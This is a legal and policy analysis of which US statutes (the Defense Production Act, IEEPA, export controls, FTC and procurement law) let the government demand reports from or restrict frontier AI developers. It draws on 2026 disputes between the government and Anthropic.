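The fine is unlikely to be a large developer's main reason to comply. Its executives could be prosecuted, it could be held in contempt if it defied a court order, and it may want government contracts. Enforcement is weaker where the government has to notice a false or incomplete report and then prove that the company acted willfully. An official reading a summary of red-teaming results can't easily tell whether the developer tested the model thoroughly or stopped when the results started to look bad.

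### Does the act reach this far?

The case for AI reporting starts with the text of section 705, which lets the president "require such reports" as he considers necessary or appropriate. That wording fits a quarterly report at least as well as a single questionnaire. The section also allows studies of industry's ability to support the national defense. The military and the operators of critical infrastructure increasingly depend on frontier models, so the government has a plausible defense reason to know who makes them and whether they are secure. Biden's order made this argument by describing its aim as the continued availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI." On that view, red-teaming results matter because they can show that a model helps attackers or behaves unpredictably, either of which would make it a defective defense supply.

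Critics answer that Congress wrote section 705 to help the president run the rest of the DPA. An official planning to buy missiles needs to know how many a factory can make, but it is much less clear which DPA contract, loan or subsidy depends on whether a chatbot can explain how to culture a virus. In their view, Biden used a law about production to supervise the safety of a product, which Congress had declined to do. The act's history gives them some support, since Congress let its most coercive economic powers lapse in the 1950s and has never added such a power over AI.

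Grabow (2026) criticizes the use of the statute more broadly in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime mobilization law into a general tool for intervening in the economy, using an ever wider idea of national defense. A recent example is the Pentagon's $400 million purchase of shares in MP Materials, a rare earths mining company, in July 2025. The company's filings cited section 303 of the act, which does not explicitly mention buying shares.

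An ordinary industrial survey asks many companies about a shortage or bottleneck in production. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that it and the Commerce Department would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what was holding back additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. The AI rule differed because it would have asked only a handful of companies, every quarter, about the dangers of what they were building.

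A one-time survey of frontier developers would probably survive a court challenge. It could cover computing capacity, security, suppliers and the reliability of models that the military uses, all of which bear on industry's ability to support defense. A permanent requirement to report on red-teaming is more vulnerable, especially if it covers models that no defense program uses. Judges might ask why an agency was using its power to study industry to do the job of a safety regulator. But the statute uses the word "reports," and a duty to report is much less drastic than a ban.

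### Why a power to ask is not a power to forbid

Section 705 entitles the government to learn from a developer that its new model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon. It does not authorize Commerce to delay the release, order more testing or require better safeguards, so the developer could report the finding honestly and release the model the next day.

The report could still be useful because officials would know which company to call and what to ask about, and they could warn hospitals or laboratories before the release. A developer might also be more careful if it knew the government would read its results. All of this depends on someone in the government understanding the report quickly.

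A president who wanted mandatory testing might try to stretch Section 705 further. It allows officials to inspect a company's "property," and government lawyers could argue that the word covers the weights of an unreleased model and that an inspection could include CAISI running its own tests. No administration is known to have tried this. Judges would probably distinguish examining a factory or its records from running thousands of experiments on a company's most valuable asset.

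It is also uncertain whether Commerce could order a developer to carry out new red-teaming. Making a company spend months producing new facts is a heavier demand than making it report facts it already has. Biden's order avoided the issue by asking only for existing results.

### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

Title I is more coercive than section 705 because it can require a company to do business. When the government places a priority rating on a contract, the company must normally accept the contract and perform it before unrated work. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors to make 30,000 ventilators. Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime with the same $10,000 maximum fine.

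In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of using the DPA. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected that threatening both actions was contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a danger to it.

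The legal argument would have depended on what the Pentagon was ordering. If it had wanted the product Anthropic already sold, on the usual terms, Title I would have given it a strong claim to priority. But Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without those limits was a different product, or that its usage policy was one of its regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that it was buying the same model, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to avoid a defense order by writing restrictions into its standard contract. Both arguments are reasonable, and the threat never reached a court in this form.

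The episode also shows that Title I is not inherently a safety power, since an official reportedly proposed using it to remove a developer's restrictions. A different president could try to use it for testing, perhaps by placing a priority order for pre-release access to a model. The developer would answer that it doesn't sell unreleased models. Even if the order succeeded, the government would have bought access for its testers but gained no right to stop the developer from releasing the model.

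### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal to rewrite the act is the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688). The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August.

The bill's most relevant change for AI reporting would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The maximum fine for officials who break confidentiality would rise by the same amount. The higher fine would pay for half an hour of computing on the cluster in the earlier example. If the general sentencing law already allows a $200,000 fine for a company, the increase would matter even less. The bill would also bar the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, but this would not prevent questions about training compute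 or most red-teaming results.

H.R. 7688 would keep the DPA's basic power to collect information without clarifying whether it covers AI safety reports. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the committee that coordinates use of the DPA. The subcommittee would study how AI and other technologies affect the national defense, but it would have no power to approve models.

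The bill would narrow Title I in several ways. Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio offered its text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. The president can currently give a contract priority when he considers this "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. Davidson's amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would delete "or appropriate," so the president would have to consider it necessary.

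The amendment would also require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads this as a condition on using Title I at all. The condition appears narrower, because the amendment puts it in the subsection on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. If courts read it that way, the Pentagon could still place a priority order with an AI developer without a declared emergency. The same subsection would limit control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days.

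H.R. 7688 would extend the expiring parts of the DPA to 30 September 2031, whereas recent extensions have lasted only months. A reporting rule that BIS proposed soon after enactment would then have several years to operate.

### The expiry date

Congress has always given much of the DPA an expiry date, and has renewed provisions of the act at least 53 times. It missed the deadline of 30 September 2025. The expiring powers lapsed during October and November, until Congress revived them in a law that also restored government funding. It has since made three short extensions:

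| Law | Signed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 (2025) | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 | 18 December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers the first two extensions, and the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025) gives the signing date of the second. The third, in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, moves the DPA's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the bill's text when it came before the House on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

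Section 705 is among the powers that expire. Congress exempted only four sections of the DPA, which appear in title 50 of the U.S. Code as follows:

- Section 4514 limits the president's power to control wages and prices.
- Section 4557 protects companies from liability for complying with DPA orders.
- Section 4558 covers voluntary agreements between companies.
- Section 4565 covers national security reviews of foreign investment.

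The information power is in section 4555, so it is not exempt from a lapse. The provision for voluntary agreements is exempt and could still be useful for AI during one. Companies that make an approved agreement to help provide for the national defense get a defense against antitrust claims. Developers might want that protection if they agreed on common tests or on delaying dangerous releases, but the government would first have to approve the agreement as a defense measure.

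Section 705 lets the president gather information while the DPA is in effect and for two years afterward, so government lawyers could cite it to keep demanding reports after 11 December. A developer would point to the expiry clause, which ends section 705 along with most of the act. It could add that a power to gather information for administering the DPA has little use once most of the act has expired. The extra two years make more sense for investigating what happened before the expiry than for starting a new reporting program.

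On 8 December 2026, two bills offered a way to renew the DPA. The first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), was a draft stopgap funding law that would move the deadline for government funding to 19 March 2027. Moving that deadline would not by itself renew the DPA, because Congress set the DPA's expiry date in a separate provision. The second was the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose predecessor had extended the DPA to September 2026. Neither bill was law on 8 December, so the DPA was still due to expire on 11 December.

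## Can emergency powers or export controls stop a model from being trained or released?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government ask what a developer is doing, while IEEPA and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let it forbid some activities. IEEPA is the emergency powers law that Trump used for his tariffs. The Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act in June 2026 to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of its newest models. Congress wrote both laws to control dealings with foreigners, so a company that trains a model in the United States for American customers can argue that neither applies to it.

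### IEEPA needs a foreign interest

A president can use IEEPA after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Congress meant the law to restrain presidents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, Congress passed it after committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. But presidents have easily met the declaration requirement, declaring dozens of emergencies under IEEPA and routinely renewing them each year.

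The president may then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." He could freeze the American assets of a foreign-owned developer, or forbid a cloud company from renting chips to one. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services.

The foreign interest is much harder to find when an American company trains a model in its own data center. If the company had a foreign investor, government lawyers could cite the Treasury's usual definition, which covers an interest "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect." The company would answer that a shareholder owns shares, not the data center. Imported chips are also a weak basis for claiming a foreign interest once the company has paid for them. After the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling, judges may be wary of other new uses of the statute.

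IEEPA also exempts "informational materials." Congress added this limit, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 so that sanctions would not stop books and films from crossing borders, and later extended it to any format or medium. In 2020, two federal judges relied on it when they blocked parts of Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information in a digital format. The government could reply that the exemption excludes some material controlled for export for nonproliferation or counterterrorism reasons, which might include a model that helps people make weapons. The Treasury also reads the exemption as covering only works that already exist. On that reading, the exemption is more likely to cover finished weights than a chatbot's answers, which don't exist until someone asks a question.

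The penalties are far heavier than the Defense Production Act's. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Without proving willfulness, the government can also impose a civil penalty of up to $377,700 (as adjusted for inflation in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

### The cloud customer proposal of January 2024

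Commerce came closest to using IEEPA on AI training in a proposed rule about cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule relied on an emergency that Barack Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. In January 2021, Trump told Commerce to require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order added an AI reporting requirement.

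Providers would have had to report any transaction they knew of with a foreign person that could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included being aware that such a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by choosing not to investigate. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model for later. It would also have been able to restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreign customers, or by customers in particular countries, if they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

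Under the rule, a cloud provider would have had to report a Singapore company renting 20,000 chips in Virginia to train a model that is good at hacking. The provider would not have had to report a Texas company doing the same, because the rule depended on whether the customer was foreign. Even the Singapore company could have continued training unless Commerce also restricted its account.

A provider that broke the rule would have faced IEEPA's penalties. But Commerce stopped taking comments in April 2024 and is not known to have issued a final rule. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. When Trump revoked Biden's order, Commerce was no longer instructed to require the AI reports. Commerce could still finish the rule on identity checks, because those came from an earlier Trump order.

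### Export controls on chips, weights and people

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department decide, even without an emergency, which goods, software and technology need a license to leave the country, and for which destinations and users. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It can put an item on a public control list or send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for a particular kind of export.

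Most of the government's export controls on AI concern chips. Since October 2022, BIS has required licenses to send the most advanced chips to China and a changing list of other places. Denying a license can slow a foreign developer's training, but an American company that installs the same chips in the United States is not exporting them. The act's power over an "in-country transfer" does not apply either, because BIS defines that as a change of user or use within a foreign country.

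Export controls apply inside the United States when the recipient is a foreign national. For example, showing controlled technology to an engineer in San Francisco who is an Indian citizen on a work visa counts as exporting it to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not cover citizens, permanent residents or refugees. It matters a great deal to AI companies because they employ many researchers from abroad.

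BIS generally does not control technology or software once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions, for example by posting it on an open website. A developer that has already released its weights can therefore let anyone in the world download them. But this exception is in BIS's own regulations, so BIS can narrow it. In 2020 it did so for computer files used to make guns, some of which now need a license before their owner can post them publicly online.

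Export control violations carry the same maximum criminal penalties as IEEPA violations. The maximum civil penalty in 2025 was almost the same, at $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction. Commerce can also take away a company's right to export.

### The diffusion rule and what replaced it

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS put model weights on the control list for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the diffusion rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a license to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or in 18 allied countries. The entry excluded published weights, as well as the weights of unpublished models trained with less compute than the best published one, because controlling them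 would have achieved little.

The rule would not have stopped anyone from training a model or selling access to it. It aimed to keep the model file from adversaries, who could run it without the developer's safeguards. It also limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, which chip companies and several allied governments strongly opposed.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation." BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review about nine months later, in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Commerce also withdrew a draft that would have required foreign operators of huge clusters to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's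 *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

The diffusion rule was still formally in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and removed most of it. The new rule is about computing power:

- Anyone sending advanced chips abroad needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
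- Exporters need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" computing at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS's limit therefore applies to customers long before they have enough computing power to train a frontier model.

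Nothing in the new rule replaces entry 4E091. As of early December 2026, the control list has no entry for model weights.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a few trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

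According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Doing anything else risked penalties. If the government treated each foreign customer as a separate violation, a thousand such customers could cost the company about $374 million.

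Commerce cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows Commerce to send a letter when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

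Whether the letter was lawful depends mostly on whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might try to control: a model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model. The case for treating weights as an export is the clearest, because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. The case for outputs is more arguable. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for operating a cyber weapon might qualify. The case is weakest for access to the running model, which is what the letter restricted.

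BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS also does not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, although a determined engineer could work backward from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make the program an export, it is hard to see why access to a model should be one, as Commerce could argue, because a rival could copy the model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, a method called distillation.

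In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to controlled items. The vote suggests that the House thought BIS lacked this power, though legislatures sometimes pass a bill just to settle a disputed point.

The procedure was also unusual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China but had never used one this broadly. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the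 head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

Commerce had a real security concern, even if its legal theory was weak. A model that finds and exploits unknown vulnerabilities would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and distillation is a known problem. But the evidence about this bypass was thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's findings.

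On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted American organizations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June he lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also made security commitments, according to a letter from Lutnick described by the German broadcaster DW. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

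One customer, Legion LegalTech, had already sued. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American company, which has developers in Canada, argued that the letter exceeded Commerce's authority. No ruling appears to have been published, and the government could argue that the case is moot because the controls were lifted. Such suits are also harder to win than the steel or tariff cases because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its judicial review provisions. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

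### Consumer protection, computer crime and nuclear secrets

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer deceives customers if, for instance, it advertises red-teaming it never did. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that "is about to violate" the law, so it could in principle try to block the release of a model that was likely to hurt its users. It would have to prove its case for each model, because the law does not require developers to get approval first.

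The FTC mostly can't regulate training, because a model that nobody has used has not injured a consumer. It can act when a company trains a model on data it obtained by deception. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. A first violation usually leads to an order like this rather than a fine, but breaking the order can cost $53,088 per violation.

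The FTC has recently been reluctant to treat a model's capabilities as a violation. In 2024 it barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool that could produce fake reviews. In December 2025 it canceled that order, citing Trump's AI Action Plan.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer or deliberately damage one, so prosecutors can charge a person who uses a model to do either. A developer that only trains or publishes a model capable of hacking has not broken into anything, and prosecutors would normally have to show that the developer intended to help with an attack. Congress also barred private suits under the act over negligent software design. Deliberate damage can bring up to ten years in prison for a first serious offense, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

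The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers fewer dangers but is much stronger. It restricts "all data" about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Many lawyers read this to include data that a private person works out without access to secrets, which is why they call such information "born secret." The Attorney General can ask a court to stop someone who is about to disclose it. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

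If government testers found that an unreleased model could produce a workable weapon design, the Justice Department could use the same provision to try to block its release. The department would have to show that releasing the model amounts to disclosing the data. The act would not apply to a model that is dangerous only because of its skill in biology or hacking. Disclosing restricted data in order to harm the United States carries a sentence of up to life in prison, and disclosing it with reason to believe that it will cause harm carries up to ten years.

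### Could the government stop a purely domestic project?

People who follow AI policy often say that no current law lets the government block a purely domestic training run or release. Their claim is strongest for a hypothetical company with only American money, engineers who are all citizens or permanent residents, and its own data center in Ohio. It plans to sell access only to Americans, after checking their identity. IEEPA wouldn't apply because it requires a foreign interest, and export controls wouldn't apply because nothing is exported, even on Commerce's broad view of access. As long as the company tells the truth and its model contains no nuclear secrets, the other laws offer at most an untested unfairness case before release, and no way to stop the training.

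The First Amendment might also protect the company. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that it probably does not protect model weights as speech, but they still classify restrictions on openly releasing a model or offering access to it as prior restraints. A prior restraint bans speech before it happens, and courts rarely allow one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

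The best counterargument is that leading developers, unlike this company, all employ foreign researchers and sell to foreign customers, so Commerce can nearly always find a foreign person whose access it can restrict by letter. In June 2026 it sent such a letter to Anthropic, and Americans lost access to a model that an American company had trained. The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide whether it was valid. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release its next model in stages, with the administration approving access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime." Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow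 the voluntary route.

Commerce could try the same thing during training by sending a letter that controls the weights of an unfinished model, where its legal theory is strongest. The developer would have to lock out its foreign engineers that day, which might stop the run in practice. Rozenshtein warns that the lockout might also remove some of the people who know how to fix the problem.

The argument that the government has no such power is weakest for open release, because a developer can't post weights on the internet for Americans only. If BIS changed its rules to treat weights like files for 3D-printed guns, requiring a license to share them with foreigners would also prevent Americans from downloading them. The developer would certainly raise a First Amendment challenge, and the outcome is hard to predict.

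The claim is therefore right about what Congress has authorized, apart from nuclear secrets and perhaps an FTC case against a harmful product. In practice, the government can do more than the claim suggests, at least for a few weeks. Commerce had much of its leverage in June because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that checked nationality could obey the same letter and keep serving its American customers.

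| Law | What triggers it | What it reaches | What it cannot reach | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | Transactions in property with a foreign interest | Wholly American transactions; most informational materials | 20 years and $1 million; civil penalty of $377,700 or twice the transaction |
| Export Control Reform Act | A listed item or an "is informed" letter | Exports, and technology shown to foreign nationals in the US | Americans' own use at home; most published material | 20 years and $1 million; civil penalty of $374,474 or twice the transaction; loss of export rights |
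| Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair or deceptive practice | False safety claims; products likely to injure consumers | Most training; any general duty to seek approval | Orders to stop or delete; $53,088 per violation of an order |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Breaking into or deliberately damaging a computer | People who attack with a model's help | Building or publishing a capable model | Up to 10 years for serious first offenses; life if someone dies |
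| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosing restricted nuclear data, or being about to | Weapons data, probably even if privately produced | Biological, cyber and other dangers | Court order to stop; up to life in prison |

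## What can the government demand as a buyer and a funder?

Emergency powers and export controls depend on a foreign link, but the government doesn't need one to set terms on its own spending. An agency that buys an AI model can ask for test results, security measures or particular features, and the developer can turn down the contract. This makes purchasing the executive branch's strongest legal basis for influencing developers without a new law. But it only works on companies that want the business, and courts have stopped presidents who used contracts to pursue goals with little connection to what the government was buying.

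### The Procurement Act

In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government can generally choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys, as a private business can. Congress passed the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services. The act lets the president prescribe the policies he "considers necessary" to carry it out, as long as they are consistent with it. Officials then turn those policies into contract clauses.

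In 1978, Jimmy Carter denied large contracts to companies that exceeded his guidelines on wages and prices. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his order because holding prices down was closely enough connected to economical purchasing. In 1995, Bill Clinton barred agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The same court struck that order down because federal labor law lets employers hire permanent replacements.

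A clause requiring a developer to hand over red-teaming results for a model an agency is buying would easily have a close enough connection, because the agency needs to know whether the model is reliable and secure. No statute entitles a vendor to withhold such results from its customer.

### The 2021 vaccine mandate

In September 2021, Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause requiring contractors to follow guidance from a federal task force. The task force then told contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19, including people who did no federal work but shared a workplace with those who did. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would finish their work sooner and at lower cost. Companies with federal contracts employ about a fifth of American workers.

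Three appeals courts ruled against the mandate: the Eleventh Circuit in August 2022, the Fifth Circuit that December and the Sixth Circuit in January 2023. Their reasoning differed somewhat, but all three thought Biden was regulating public health through a law about purchasing. The Eleventh Circuit observed that when Congress wants contractors to serve a social policy, such as keeping workplaces drug-free, it usually passes a specific law. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that under the government's theory, a president could make contractors' employees lose weight, since obesity also causes absences.

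The Ninth Circuit disagreed in April 2023. It held that the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers, did not apply to a power that Congress had given the president himself. But Biden ended the mandate the next month, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling because the dispute was over. The Supreme Court never decided the question. Appeals courts have since split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees, which the Fifth and Tenth Circuits accepted and the Ninth Circuit rejected.

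Suppose a president ordered agencies to buy nothing from a company unless it let CAISI test all its frontier models before release. The government could make a good case that testing a model an agency planned to use would keep the agency from buying a defective product. To justify testing a model the company sold only to consumers, the government would have to argue that the testing made its purchases of other products more economical, which resembles the argument the three courts rejected. The connection between testing and purchasing would be weaker still if the company sold the government only office software.

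### What AI contracts require now

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued the two revised memoranda that Trump had ordered in January, one on how agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it. The first requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before relying on it. The term broadly covers AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. For example, an agency that uses a model to screen disability claims has to test it under realistic conditions and monitor it afterward. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and national security systems are exempt. The second memorandum directs agencies to write contracts that let them do this testing and monitoring.

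Under Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI," agencies must also buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In guidance issued that December, the budget office told agencies to ask vendors for documents such as a model card, which describes a model and how its developer evaluated it. A card may cover safety tests, but the guidance does not require the developer to have run any specific ones.

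The testing that federal purchasing rules require therefore measures how well a model performs a government job. None of these rules requires a developer to show that its model won't help someone build a biological weapon, or to submit the model to CAISI before a sale. A model could pass an agency's tests for sorting claims and still be dangerous when someone else uses it.

The military does its own testing. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluated each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They gave each model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the evaluations.

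In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to remove developers' usage restrictions by putting "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. GSA, the agency that handles much of the government's civilian purchasing, proposed a similar clause in March. By then, the Pentagon's version had led to a public break with Anthropic.

### The dispute over Claude

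Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on the Pentagon's systems and had no technical means of enforcing the limits there.

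That autumn, while negotiating a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

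On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act against it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The government responded in three steps:

- On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
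- About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- On 3 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation, which barred Anthropic from supplying certain Pentagon systems directly or through another contractor.

Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the government had never applied such a designation to an American company. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

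The lost agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the $139 million of computing in the earlier example of a single training run. The wider ban was a much greater threat to Anthropic, which estimated that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense-related clients and billions of dollars in total in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns.

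### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Both require him to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each statute in a separate court, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

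| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| When Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
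| Where officials can exclude the supplier | The Pentagon's national security systems | An agency's purchases of covered information technology |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August 2026 | Lost on 25 September 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked all three steps in March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

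Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company making this claim must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

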